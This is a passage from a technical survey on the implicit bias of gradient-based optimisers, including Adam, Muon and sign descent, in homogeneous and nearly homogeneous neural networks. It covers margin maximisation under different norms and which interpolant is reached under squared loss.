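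In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved a general theorem for linear models trained by steepest descent on the exponential loss ℒ. For any norm, any separable dataset and small enough steps, the smallest margin divided by ‖w‖ tends to its largest possible value γ. The argument for infinitely small steps uses the dual norm of the gradient, s. Because some separator of norm 1 has margin γ, s is at least γℒ. The loss falls at rate s², so log(1/ℒ) rises at a rate of at least γs, while ‖w‖ grows at a rate of at most s. In the long run, log(1/ℒ) is therefore at least about γ‖w‖. Every example's margin is at least log(1/ℒ), so the smallest margin is also at least about γ‖w‖.

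The direction of w converges if only one direction attains the largest margin. The Euclidean norm guarantees this, but the other norms do not. For the single training example (1, 0), every vector (1, b) with |b| ≤ 1 attains the largest margin under the largest-coordinate norm.

Batch size matters more for sign descent than for gradient descent. With one example per step, each update adds a multiple of the sign vector of y_i x_i, however well the classifier already fits that example. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) points out that w then converges in direction to the sum of these sign vectors. For the examples (2, 1) and (1, −1/2), both labelled +1, that sum points along (1, 0), while the largest-coordinate separator points along (1, −2/3) and the Euclidean one along (1, −1/2). The same paper proves that momentum close enough to 1 restores the largest-coordinate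 separator.

### The two-point dataset again

The norm also changes which network has the largest margin. Take two ReLU neurons and the points x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. Under the Euclidean norm, this network has one neuron pointing along each input. Under the largest-coordinate norm, its neurons point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and all six weights have the same size. Muon's norm for a network is the largest spectral norm of any layer. Under this norm, the neurons also point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), because two orthogonal weight vectors of equal length keep the spectral norm of the hidden layer low.

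These networks classify some inputs differently. At (1, −2), the Euclidean network has a positive output, while the other two output zero.

The largest-coordinate margin also keeps growing with width, because duplicating both neurons doubles the margins without increasing the largest weight. Duplication does not increase the Euclidean margin.

### Homogeneous networks

*Flavors of Margin*, by Tsilivis, Gronich, Kempe and Vardi, extends Lyu and Li's theorem to steepest descent in any norm. The result relies on the same assumptions, so it applies to ReLU networks, but only when the steps are infinitely small.

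Lyu and Li's proof splits the velocity into perpendicular parts, which requires Euclidean geometry. Tsilivis and colleagues instead use the dual norm of the gradient, s. As in the linear argument above, the loss falls at rate s² while ‖θ‖ grows at a rate of at most s. These rates and Euler's identity together imply that the smoothed margin, defined with the method's own norm, never decreases.

Every limit point of the direction is then the direction of a KKT point for minimising ½‖θ‖² in that norm. The first KKT equation changes from θ = Σ_i λ_i h_i to the condition that Σ_i λ_i h_i lies in the subdifferential of ½‖θ‖². In the largest-coordinate norm, this sum can be non-zero only at weights with the largest absolute value, so a weight can be smaller only if changing it would not improve the weighted margins to first order.

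An earlier version of the paper (ICLR 2025) guaranteed true KKT points only for norms whose square is smooth, which excluded sign descent and coordinate descent. The newer proof covers both by showing directly that each limit point is stationary, but it gives no estimate of how close training is to stationarity at a finite time.

### A small constant decides Adam's margin

Adaptive methods divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's past size. In RMSProp and Adam, the divisor is roughly √(ε + an average of recent squared gradients), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε and momentum are zero and the average covers only the current gradient, the update is exactly sign descent.

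Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*, kept ε fixed and removed momentum. As the loss tends to zero, the squared gradients become negligible next to ε, so the gradient for every weight is divided by the same constant. Late in training, the method is therefore gradient descent with a rescaled step size, and its limit points are KKT points of the Euclidean margin-maximisation problem.

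AdaGrad adds up all past squared gradients instead of averaging recent ones, and the sums converge to finite limits that differ from weight to weight. If h_j is the resulting multiplier on weight j's gradient, the limit points are KKT points for minimising ½Σ_j θ_j²/h_j. The h_j depend on the whole path, so the margin problem does too. Gunasekar and colleagues had already found that for linear classifiers AdaGrad's limit can depend on the starting point and the step size.

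For infinitely small steps, Wang and colleagues use Lyu and Li's assumptions, which allow ReLU. They also prove convergence to a single direction for definable networks by adapting Ji and Telgarsky's inequalities. Their result for finite steps requires twice continuously differentiable outputs with bounded second derivatives, which excludes ReLU. It also requires learning rates that stay between a positive lower bound and an upper limit.

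Ordinary training rarely reaches the stage that the Euclidean result describes. Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish two MNIST digits, using Adam with the default ε = 10^(−8). After the networks fitted the training set, Adam first increased the largest-coordinate margin, as sign descent does. That margin then fell, and the Euclidean margin slowly began to rise. The switch required a loss below 10^(−7), long after training and test accuracy had levelled off.

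### Muon has the same problem

Practical versions of Muon do not compute UVᵀ exactly. They divide the gradient by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) plus a constant of 10^(−7), then apply a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that for linear classifiers this approximation eventually changes which margin Muon maximises. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, each round multiplies the singular values by about 3.44, and the total factor of about 485 is too small to bring them near 1. The update is then close to gradient descent with a large step, the accumulated error stays bounded, and the direction converges to the Euclidean separator.

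They illustrate this with one matrix input, diag(2, 1), the matrix form of the example above. The ratio of the two diagonal weights should be 2 for the Euclidean separator and 1 for the spectral one. Over 500,000 updates with a step size of 0.05, the ratio approached 2 for every positive constant they tried. With the constant set to zero, the usual polynomial gives a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither separator.

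The theorem requires very small steps, below 10^(−9) for the logistic loss, an input of norm 1 and Muon's default constant, even without momentum. Wu and colleagues also show how to recover the spectral separator, using a cubic polynomial and a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of training time. Their formula gives 63 rounds at step 300,000. They leave the case of non-linear networks as an open question.

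### Momentum, and what the 2026 theorems assume

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, February 2026) studies idealised versions of both optimisers, with ε = 0 for Adam and exact UVᵀ for Muon. Its first theorem is about steepest descent with normalised steps and no momentum. The theorem allows ReLU and assumes that the loss is below 1 at some time, but it covers only limit points. It already follows from the work of Tsilivis and colleagues, because normalising changes only the speed of the flow.

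The theorems with momentum are new. Momentum replaces the gradient with an exponentially weighted average of past gradients, and the proof depends on showing that this average eventually points the same way as the current gradient. That requires a decaying learning rate. Suppose L = 2 and the learning rate is t^(−a), with a < 1. With normalised steps, ‖θ‖ grows like t^(1−a). The logarithm of the gradient's norm is of order −‖θ‖², so it changes at a rate of order t^(1−2a), which tends to zero only if a > 1/2. In general, the paper requires the learning rate to shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1) while its integral stays infinite.

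For Adam, the ratio of the averaged gradient to the root of the averaged square then tends to the gradient's sign, at least for weights with a noticeable share of the total gradient. The limit is a KKT point in the largest-coordinate norm. For Muon it is a KKT point in the largest spectral norm. Many people train the matrices with Muon and the remaining weights with Adam, and the norm for this combination is the larger of two numbers:

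- the largest spectral norm of the matrices, multiplied by Adam's base learning rate and divided by Muon's;
- the largest absolute value among the weights that Adam trains.

Changing the ratio of the two learning rates therefore changes the margin problem.

All these momentum theorems assume that the direction converges and that its limit has a positive margin. They also require continuously differentiable outputs, which squared ReLU provides. For ReLU, Gronich and Vardi also assume that the gradients of the outputs, divided by ‖θ‖^(L−1), converge. This holds if each neuron eventually stays active or inactive on each example, but it appeared to fail in their ReLU runs on MNIST.

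| Method | Norm in the margin problem | ReLU covered | Single limiting direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest descent flow | The method's own | Yes | Proved for the Euclidean norm only |
| RMSProp and Adam, ε > 0, no momentum | Euclidean | Yes, for the flow | Proved for definable networks |
| AdaGrad | Weighted Euclidean | Yes, for the flow | Proved for definable networks |
| Adam, ε = 0 | Largest coordinate | With an extra assumption | Assumed |
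| Muon, exact UVᵀ | Largest spectral norm | With an extra assumption | Assumed |

Gronich and Vardi list directional convergence for Adam and Muon as an open problem. The general theorem that Do and colleagues proved in November 2026 does not solve it, because for paths that go to infinity the theorem covers only ordinary gradient flow. They also cite a smooth function, built from polynomial conditions and hence definable, whose gradient flow in a suitable non-Euclidean metric goes to infinity without a limiting direction. That metric varies from point to point, whereas the norms here are fixed, so the example does not settle the question for sign descent or Muon.

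### Comparing margins in practice

Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer ReLU and squared-ReLU networks to separate even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. They used ten random seeds and a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8), trained to a loss of 10^(−8), and set Adam's constant to 10^(−20) to make it negligible. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. Signum (sign descent with momentum) ranked first on the largest-coordinate margin, and Adam ranked second. A four-layer ReLU network trained on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images of cats and aeroplanes showed the same pattern.

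The reported evidence for convergence in direction is that the weights had a cosine above 0.99 with the final weights throughout the second half of each MNIST run. This is weaker than it sounds, because the total length of the steps grows like t^(0.2) and so increases by only about 15% in the second half. If the norm has grown in proportion to that length, the halfway and final weights under normalised gradient descent would have a cosine of about 0.99 even if all the later movement were perpendicular to the halfway weights.

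In experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, a larger margin in the right norm did not explain test accuracy. They labelled Gaussian inputs with a sparse ReLU network and trained wider networks on this data, using 20 random seeds. Coordinate descent, which favours sparse weights, generalised best. But switching to it from gradient descent once the network fitted the training set helped only marginally, so most of its advantage came from early training, before the margin theorems apply.

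The choice of optimiser can also change the shape of the decision boundary. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks on a mixture of Gaussian clusters for which the best possible classifier has a bent boundary. Gradient descent learned a linear classifier, while Adam and sign descent learned bent boundaries closer to the best one.

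## Biases, skip connections and smooth activations

Most of the theorems so far assume that the network is exactly homogeneous, but many ordinary two-layer networks are not. The theory has two main extensions to such networks. One scales different parameters at different rates, and the other allows for an error that becomes negligible as the weights grow.

### What breaks exact scaling

Adding a bias to a hidden neuron preserves homogeneity in the parameters, because the bias is a weight on a constant input of 1. With ReLU and both layers trained, the network is still homogeneous of degree 2.

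Three other common features do break homogeneity:

- an output bias, a trainable number a added to f(x);
- a linear skip connection, a term u·x with its own trainable weights;
- a smooth activation, such as softplus, log(1 + e^z), or GELU, which is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Multiplying all parameters by c multiplies each ReLU neuron's contribution by c², but multiplies the output bias a and the skip connection u·x only by c, so the network is not homogeneous. If the output weights v_j are fixed and only the other parameters are scaled, the network is homogeneous of degree 1 even with these extra terms. With GELU or softplus, the output does not scale by any fixed power of c, because the curved part of the activation has a fixed width.

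An output bias adds no new functions if the neurons have biases, since a neuron with w = 0 and b > 0 already outputs a constant. But it changes how much that constant adds to ‖θ‖². An output bias a adds a², whereas a balanced neuron producing the same constant adds 2|a|, which is smaller when |a| > 2.

Nacson and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2019 for sums of homogeneous models with separate parameters. Minimising the loss at each norm eliminates the model of lowest degree as the norm grows, provided the other models can fit the data without it. Gradient descent does not necessarily eliminate it.

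### One neuron and a skip connection

On the two-point dataset, x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4) with both labels +1, gradient flow does discard the skip connection in a simple case. Take one balanced ReLU neuron with w = (0, b) and v = b, and a skip term with u = (0, s). Both margins equal

q = b²/4 + s/4,

where scaling by c multiplies the first term by c² and the second by c. Under the exponential loss,

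db/dt = ½ e^(−q) b and ds/dt = ½ e^(−q).

Dividing one equation by the other gives db/ds = b. If the path starts at b = 1 and s = 0, then s = log b throughout. When b reaches 100, s is only 4.6, so the neuron contributes 2,500 to each margin and the skip term contributes 1.15. The direction of θ therefore tends to that of the neuron alone.

The skip term still decides the class of inputs with a negative second coordinate, where the neuron outputs zero.

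### Scaling different parameters at different rates

*The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura et al., 2022) restores exact scaling by giving each parameter θ_k its own rate λ_k ≥ 0. A network is quasi-homogeneous if multiplying every θ_k by c^(λ_k) multiplies the output by c. For a two-layer ReLU network, the output bias and skip weights have rate 1, and all other parameters have rate 1/2. Euler's identity becomes Σ_k λ_k θ_k ∂f/∂θ_k = f, and much of Lyu and Li's argument carries over with the same loss threshold.

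The margin problem changes, however. As c grows, parameters with the highest rate come to dominate the norm, and only they appear in the objective:

minimise ½ Σ λ_k θ_k² over the parameters with the highest rate, subject to q_i ≥ 1 for every example.

In a two-layer ReLU network with an output bias and no skip connection, this means minimising only the size of the output bias, with no penalty on the hidden and output weights.

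Kunin and colleagues prove that the suitably normalised parameters tend to a KKT point of this problem, assuming that they converge. They also assume that no network can separate the data if its normalised highest-rate parameters are too close to zero. This rules out datasets that the ReLU part can separate alone, including the two-point dataset. An output bias is necessary if, for example, the hidden layer has no biases and the one-dimensional inputs 1 and 2 have opposite labels, because the ReLU part then has the same sign on both.

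Kunin and colleagues conjecture that when the highest-rate parameters are unnecessary, training discards them and minimises the norm of the next group. The path with s = log b fits this conjecture.

Minimising only part of the norm can make a classifier fragile. Kunin and colleagues consider two classes that fill balls of radius r around μ and −μ, with ‖μ‖ = 1. In their linear classifier, the weight on each input coordinate is either a single parameter or a product of several. When each product has two parameters, the classifier is a diagonal two-layer linear network with skip connections on some inputs.

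The ordinary maximum-margin boundary lies at distance 1 − r from each ball. Suppose the part of μ in the product coordinates has length 0.5. For r = 0.51, the paper's formula puts the network's boundary only 0.15 from each ball, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary one. As r falls towards 0.5, this distance tends to zero even though the balls move further apart. The product coordinates are then almost sufficient to separate the data, and training uses them as much as possible because this keeps the single weights small.

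In their experiment with three groups of parameters, robustness collapsed near r = 0.5, as predicted. Below that radius, the single weights became unnecessary. Robustness recovered, then collapsed again near r = 0.25, where the next group also became unnecessary.

The same framework covers normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's activations to a fixed size. The weights before such a layer have rate 0, so the margin problem involves only the norm of the last layer. GELU and softplus networks also fit the definition, with rate 1 for the output weights and rate 0 for the hidden ones. But the theorem then assumes that the hidden weights themselves converge, and this assumption fails if they keep growing along with the output weights.

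### Allowing a small error in Euler's identity

Cai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on non-homogeneous deep networks, keep a single degree L and let Euler's identity fail slightly. They call a network nearly homogeneous of degree L if there are polynomials p and q, of degree at most L and with non-negative coefficients, such that

|θ·h − L f(x_i)| ≤ p′(‖θ‖), ‖h‖ ≤ q′(‖θ‖) and |f(x_i)| ≤ q(‖θ‖)

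for every θ, every training input x_i and every h in the Clarke subdifferential of f(x_i) with respect to θ. The error in Euler's identity can therefore grow no faster than ‖θ‖^(L−1), while the output can grow like ‖θ‖^L.

For a ReLU network with a skip connection, L = 2 and the error is |u·x_i|, which is at most ‖θ‖ if all inputs have length at most 1.

The modified margin subtracts a correction for this error:

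(log(1/ℒ) − p_a(‖θ‖)) / ‖θ‖^L.

Here p_a is a polynomial of degree at most L − 1, computed from the coefficients of p. For the skip network, p_a(r) = r.

To see why this correction is enough, write ρ = ‖θ‖ and repeat Lyu and Li's calculation for the skip network. The norm now grows at a rate satisfying

½ dρ²/dt ≥ ℒ (2 log(1/ℒ) − ρ),

where the −ρ allows for the skip term's error. Subtracting ρ in the numerator of the modified margin costs another ρ, because ρ increases during training. Together these turn 2 log(1/ℒ) into 2(log(1/ℒ) − ρ), which is exactly twice the new numerator. The radial terms then cancel as before, and only the non-negative contribution from the change in direction remains.

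The argument requires a positive numerator, so at some time the loss must satisfy

ℒ < e^(−p_a(‖θ‖)).

For a homogeneous network, p_a = 0 and the condition is the usual ℒ < 1. For other networks it can be much stricter. The inputs in the two-point dataset have length 1.03, so the path with s = log b must satisfy log(1/ℒ) > 1.03‖θ‖. The loss along this path falls below 1 at b ≈ 1.5, but the path meets the stricter condition only at b ≈ 6.1, where the loss is about 0.0001.

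Once the condition holds, it continues to hold, and the modified margin keeps increasing. The loss and the norm change at the same rates as for a homogeneous network of degree L. The modified margin approaches the normalised margin more slowly, with a relative error of order 1/√(log t) for L = 2 instead of 1/log t.

### Direction converges, but the KKT proof needs more

Under the same two conditions, Cai and colleagues prove that the direction converges for definable networks, by adapting Ji and Telgarsky's argument to the modified margin.

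To describe the limit, Cai and colleagues use the large-norm version of the network,

f_H(θ; x) = lim f(rθ; x)/r^L as r → ∞,

which is exactly homogeneous. For a ReLU network with a skip connection, f_H is the ReLU part alone. The margin problem has the constraints y_i f_H(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 and still minimises the whole norm, so any KKT point has u = 0.

Their proof that the limit is a KKT point also assumes that f is continuously differentiable in θ and that its gradient approaches a homogeneous limit with an error smaller than order ‖θ‖^(L−1). These conditions imply that f_H is continuously differentiable away from θ = 0. A ReLU network with a skip connection violates them because it has kinks. GELU and softplus networks are smooth, but they also violate them because their f_H is a ReLU network.

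For ReLU with a skip connection, the assumption seems stronger than necessary. The skip term only adds the fixed vector x to the u-coordinates of the gradient, and this becomes negligible next to the gradient of the ReLU part.

The difficulty is more serious for GELU. If a neuron's input on some example stays bounded while its weights grow, then in the limit that input is at the kink of ReLU, where the KKT conditions allow any slope between 0 and 1. GELU's slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13, so the limiting gradient could lie outside the allowed set. Softplus avoids this particular problem because its slope always lies between 0 and 1.

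### Testing common activations

For an activation φ that grows at most linearly, the main test is whether |φ(z) − zφ′(z)| stays bounded. Emmanouilidis and colleagues use the same bound in their large-step theorems. The table applies Cai and colleagues' conditions to two-layer networks with both layers trained (L = 2). The last two columns assume that training reaches the starting condition.

| Activation | Upper bound on \|φ(z) − zφ′(z)\| | Large-norm network f_H | Direction converges | Limit is a KKT point |
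|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a skip connection | 0 | ReLU | Yes | Not covered |
| GELU | 0.29 | ReLU | Yes | Not covered |
| SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.44 | ReLU | Yes | Not covered |
| Softplus | 0.69 | ReLU | Yes | Not covered |
| Tanh | 1 | Zero | Not covered | Not covered |

Both conclusions follow if the activation is squared, because a squared-softplus network has L = 3 and approaches a squared-ReLU network, which is continuously differentiable. They also follow for squared ReLU with a skip connection.

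Tanh satisfies the condition on |φ(z) − zφ′(z)| but not the starting condition. Because tanh is bounded, the output grows only in proportion to the output weights, and dividing it by r² gives f_H = 0. Cai and colleagues show that |f − f_H| never exceeds p_a(‖θ‖), so no margin can exceed p_a(‖θ‖) and the loss can never fall below e^(−p_a(‖θ‖)). Do and colleagues' theorem still shows that the direction converges, but not that the limit is a KKT point. Softmax and normalisation layers also have bounded outputs, but they do not meet even the definition of near-homogeneity.

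For smooth activations, the starting condition becomes stricter as the network gets wider. For a GELU network with m neurons, adding up the neurons' errors gives p_a(r) = 0.29√m r. With 100 neurons and ‖θ‖ = 10, the condition requires a loss below about 2 × 10^(−13). This is a worst-case bound, and a particular network may behave well long before it meets the condition.

Cai and colleagues also cover gradient descent with any fixed step size, provided the loss is small enough relative to that step and the network's second derivatives do not grow too fast. GELU and softplus networks meet the second condition when the output weights are fixed, but not when both layers are trained, because the second derivative with respect to w_j is proportional to v_j.

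### When the starting condition never holds

If f_H can separate the data at some θ, multiplying that θ by a large enough number satisfies the starting condition. But gradient flow may never reach such a point. Cai and colleagues prove that it reaches one for a two-neuron leaky ReLU network with skip connections, trained on mirror-image data from zero weights.

It can fail when a neuron is frozen. If a network with one ReLU neuron and a skip connection is trained on the same two-point dataset, and the neuron starts inactive on both points, only u changes and the network trains as a linear classifier. The loss tends to zero and the direction converges, but no margin ever exceeds ‖u‖/4, far below the required 1.03‖θ‖. The same network on the same data can therefore converge to a direction in which only the neuron or only the skip term is nonzero, depending on the initialisation.

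Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026) prove in *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* that this can happen without a dead ReLU neuron. Their model predicts the next number in a sequence as a weighted sum of earlier ones and feeds its predictions back in, so after several steps the output is a polynomial in the weights. In one example with a single training sequence, the margin is a polynomial of degree 4 but grows only in proportion to ‖θ‖. Gradient descent from zero weights drives the loss to zero but never meets Cai and colleagues' condition.

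Katzhendler and colleagues define a margin's effective degree as the power of ‖θ‖ at which the margin grows. For polynomial models, they prove that the limiting direction is a KKT point of a margin problem based on these effective degrees. In this problem, the examples with the lowest effective degree must have margins of at least 1, and the rest must have non-negative margins. The theorem assumes that the loss tends to zero, the direction converges and every effective degree is a whole number. It does not apply to ReLU, GELU or softplus networks.

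### Margins that settle in practice

These results partly explain why margins levelled off in Ji and Telgarsky's DenseNet experiment. Cai and colleagues show that DenseNets without batch normalisation are nearly homogeneous of degree L, the number of layers. If such a network meets the starting condition, each margin divided by ‖θ‖^L converges under gradient flow, and so do the ratios between margins.

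The theorem does not cover the usual DenseNet architecture, which includes batch normalisation. DenseNet's high degree also makes the range of norms even narrower than for the degree-5 network in the same experiment. If ‖θ‖^L grows in proportion to log(1/ℒ), a tenfold increase in log(1/ℒ) increases the parameter norm of a 121-layer DenseNet by only about 2%.

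## Squared loss, where weights usually stay finite

In regression, a network can fit its training data exactly at finite weights. The targets y_i are now arbitrary numbers, and training minimises the squared loss

½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

With the squared loss, the gradient is zero and training stops once every output equals its target. The initial weights can therefore affect the result permanently, whereas with the exponential or logistic loss the weights keep growing and late gradients can outweigh their influence. So researchers ask which interpolant, or exact fit to the data, training reaches.

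For a linear model with squared loss, gradient flow converges to the interpolant nearest its starting point w(0). Every gradient is a linear combination of the inputs, so w − w(0) is also a linear combination of them, and the nearest interpolant is the only one that differs from w(0) in this way. If w(0) = 0, it is the interpolant with the smallest norm. For a single example x = (2, 1) with target 1, gradient flow from the origin converges to (2/5, 1/5). From (0, 1) it does not move, because (0, 1) already fits the example. Under the exponential loss with label +1, w would converge in direction to (2, 1) from both starting points.

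Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, show that the same answer holds for a single neuron σ(w·x) if the activation is strictly monotonic, like leaky ReLU. Inverting σ then turns each target into a linear equation for w. This fails for ReLU when a target is zero, because any w with w·x_i ≤ 0 fits it.

### One ReLU neuron already breaks the rule

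Vardi and Shamir's example has the inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. The first two examples force w = (5, −1, s), and the shortest such vector has s = 0. Starting from w = 0, with the slope of ReLU at zero set to 1 so that training can begin, gradient flow ends at a value of s that depends on γ:

| γ | Final s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Between −0.045 and −0.035 |
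| 2 | Between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | Between −0.22 and −0.20 |

The cause is a temporary rise in the second weight, w₂. At first the negative gradient points along (120, 20, 0), so w₂ becomes positive and the neuron gives the third example a positive output. That example's target is zero, so fitting it lowers both w₂ and w₃. Later, fitting the first two examples moves w₂ towards −1, and the neuron becomes inactive on the third. After that, w₃ never returns to zero, because the first two inputs have a third coordinate of zero.

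Even at γ = 5, the final vector is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest one. But the example rules out every exact rule of the form "training selects the interpolant that minimises R(w)", where R is a fixed function of the weights. Among all s ≤ 0, R would have to be smallest at s = 0 for γ = 0 and at s ≈ −0.04 for γ = 1, so it would have to take the same value at both points.

Rotating the inputs rotates the training path, and scaling the targets scales it. So R(w) = R(w + v) for every non-zero w and every v perpendicular to w whose length is a certain fixed fraction of ‖w‖. For two nearby vectors of equal length, adding a suitable v to each gives the same point, so R can depend only on length. Each addition also lengthens the vector by a fixed factor without changing R. Since R never decreases outward along the half-line, it is also constant between these lengths. R is therefore constant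 everywhere except possibly at w = 0. The argument works in three or more dimensions.

The norm still describes the outcome approximately. Let w* be any interpolant. For any non-decreasing activation,

d/dt ½‖w − w*‖² = −Σ_i [σ(w·x_i) − σ(w*·x_i)] σ′(w·x_i) (w·x_i − w*·x_i) ≤ 0,

because the first and last factors never have opposite signs. The path therefore never moves further from w*. If it converges to an interpolant, the triangle inequality gives

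‖w(∞) − w(0)‖ ≤ 2‖w* − w(0)‖.

From a start at zero, the final norm is at most twice the smallest possible.

### What this proves for a hidden layer

For networks with a hidden layer, Vardi and Shamir analyse only the case of one hidden neuron, f(x) = vσ(w·x), starting from w = 0 and v = ε. As ε tends to zero, the final weights become balanced, meaning that v = ‖w‖. They conclude that R must be constant on all non-zero balanced weights, so no fixed function can explain why training reaches one set of these weights rather than another.

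This theorem assumes that gradient flow fits the same three-point data for γ = 0 and γ = 5, and that for γ = 5 the third coordinate of vw tends to a negative number as ε → 0. Vardi and Shamir do not prove this assumption, but they support it with simulations for ε from 1 down to 10^(−5), each trained to a loss below 10^(−15).

The result rules out a universal preference for small norm or sparsity, because a rule for networks of every width would also have to hold at width 1. Exact rules could still exist for restricted data or for wider networks.

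### Orthogonal inputs: the smallest norm

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, found such a rule for orthogonal inputs of length 1. They trained both layers of a ReLU network from small, balanced random weights. Their result assumes that all targets are non-zero and that the sum of squares of the positive targets differs from that of the negative targets. It also assumes that, at the start of training, at least one neuron with a positive output weight is active on all examples with positive targets, and at least one neuron with a negative output weight is active on all examples with negative targets.

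Gradient flow then fits the data exactly if the initial scale is small enough. As that scale tends to zero, the final parameters tend to an interpolant with the smallest ‖θ‖. The learned function therefore also has the smallest variation norm, which also appears in Chizat and Bach's margin problem. Here the network has finite width, and the proof establishes convergence instead of assuming it.

The limit is equivalent to two neurons:

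f(x) = σ(u₊·x) − σ(u₋·x),

where u₊ is the sum of y_k x_k over positive targets and u₋ the sum of |y_k| x_k over negative ones. Its variation norm is ‖u₊‖ + ‖u₋‖.

In their experiment, the inputs are −0.5 and 2 on a line, with targets −1 and 1. Adding a constant second coordinate of 1 for the bias makes the two input vectors orthogonal, though not of unit length. The predicted function is

f(x) = σ(0.4x + 0.2) − σ(0.8 − 0.4x).

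The bent function has slope 0.8 between the two points and 0.4 outside them. A straight line also fits the data, but its variation norm is 2, compared with 1.34 for the bent function. Training a network of 60 neurons produced a function with two kinks, as predicted.

### Why regression needs the whole path

In the classification results for orthogonally separable data, the early alignment of neurons is enough to classify every example correctly, and Lyu and Li's theorem then applies. No comparable theorem identifies the end point in regression, so Boursier and colleagues have to analyse training to the end.

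After alignment, one group of neurons grows until it fits all the positive targets, while the others remain tiny. The network then stays near a saddle point until the second group has grown enough to fit the negative targets. The order is reversed if the negative targets have the larger sum of squares. In the two-point experiment, the network left its first plateau after about 5,000 steps and its second after about 11,000. Orthogonality keeps the growing neurons from turning, because training on one example changes a neuron's input only for that example. Near the end, the loss satisfies ‖∇ℒ‖² ≥ cℒ for some c > 0, so the network converges exponentially to a nearby interpolant.

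The initial scale matters much more with squared loss than in the margin theorems. The proof requires initial weights of order e^(−Cn)/√m for some constant C, where m is the width, although larger weights seemed to work in practice. In a separate experiment with five points on a line, small initial weights gave a function with few kinks. When the initial weights were 100,000 times larger, the neurons barely moved, and the result was close to the interpolant for the fixed tangent kernel.

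### Networks of moderate width

The requirement on the initial neurons is hard to meet. With ten positive targets, a random neuron has a positive output weight and is active on all ten examples with probability 1/2,048. With 50 positive targets, the probability is about 4 × 10^(−16).

*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that far fewer neurons are enough to fit the data when the inputs have small enough inner products and each neuron starts with |v_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖. For 100 examples, 37 neurons give at least a 99% chance of reaching zero loss, at any initial scale. Random inputs satisfy the inner-product condition with high probability once the dimension is of order n². The proof shows that every example keeps at least one active neuron of the right sign, but it does not identify which interpolant training reaches.

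For exactly orthogonal inputs, Town and colleagues narrowed this gap in May 2026. They cite a 2025 proof by Boursier, Bowditch, Englert and Lazić that networks with fewer than about 2^n neurons usually miss the smallest norm. Their own theorem bounds how far they miss it. As the initial scale tends to zero, the limit satisfies, with high probability,

½‖θ‖² ≤ 5(√n₊ + √n₋) max_i |y_i|,

where n₊ and n₋ count the positive and negative targets. When all targets are ±1, the minimum is √n₊ + √n₋, so the learned network is within a factor of 5 of it.

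The bound comes from how neurons divide the data. Each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining examples of its sign. If each fitted exactly half, the positive examples would contribute √(n₊/2) + √(n₊/4) + …, which is about 2.4√n₊.

The theorem is informative mainly when n̄, the smaller of n₊ and n₋, is very large. Its failure probability shrinks like exp(−c n̄^(1/8)), and n̄^(1/8) is only 10 when n̄ is a hundred million. The bound also does not improve with width, so it is still unknown how the norm approaches its minimum as the network grows.

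### Random inputs in high dimension

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study gradient descent with finite steps on random inputs that are only nearly orthogonal. Each input is a linear transformation of a vector whose coordinates are independent, mean-zero and sub-Gaussian (their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's). The targets can take any values whose magnitudes lie between two positive bounds. For standard Gaussian inputs, the dimension d must be at least a large constant times n². The variance can differ between directions, as long as a few directions don't dominate.

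The main theorems cover networks with one hidden neuron, or two with opposite output signs. Training changes only the hidden weights, and every neuron starts slightly active on every example. After the first step, the neuron with positive output sign is active on exactly the examples with positive targets, and the other neuron is active on exactly the rest. Training each neuron is then linear regression on the examples that activate it.

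For standard Gaussian inputs, the positive neuron's final weights are at a distance of order √(n₋/d) from its weights in the minimum-norm solution, and the negative neuron's are at a distance of order √(n₊/d). Lai and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to constants, and describe the learned and minimum-norm solutions as very close in high dimension.

The gap is small only in absolute terms, because the weights are similarly short. Fitting n₊ targets of size 1 takes a weight vector of length about √(n₊/d). With equal numbers of positive and negative targets, the gap is therefore a roughly constant fraction of the solution's length, and increasing d does not reduce that fraction.

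The gap arises in the same way as the leftover weight in Vardi and Shamir's example. With step size c/d, the first step subtracts about (c/d)|y_j| x_j from the positive neuron for every negative target y_j. The neuron is then inactive on x_j, and later steps never remove this component. Each of the n₋ components has length of order 1/√d, and they are nearly orthogonal, so their sum has length of order √(n₋/d). Under gradient flow, x_j would stop changing the neuron as soon as the neuron became inactive on it. On exactly orthogonal inputs, the whole gap would therefore come from the finite first step. The theorem requires a step size of order 1/d, so it doesn't describe gradient flow.

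The starting condition is also unlikely to arise at random, since a random neuron is active on all n nearly orthogonal inputs with probability about 2^(−n). In simulations with a random start, a single neuron that began inactive on an example with a positive target stayed inactive on it and never fitted it. For more than two neurons, Lai and colleagues have results only when different neurons start active on separate groups of examples.

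### When the weights still go to infinity

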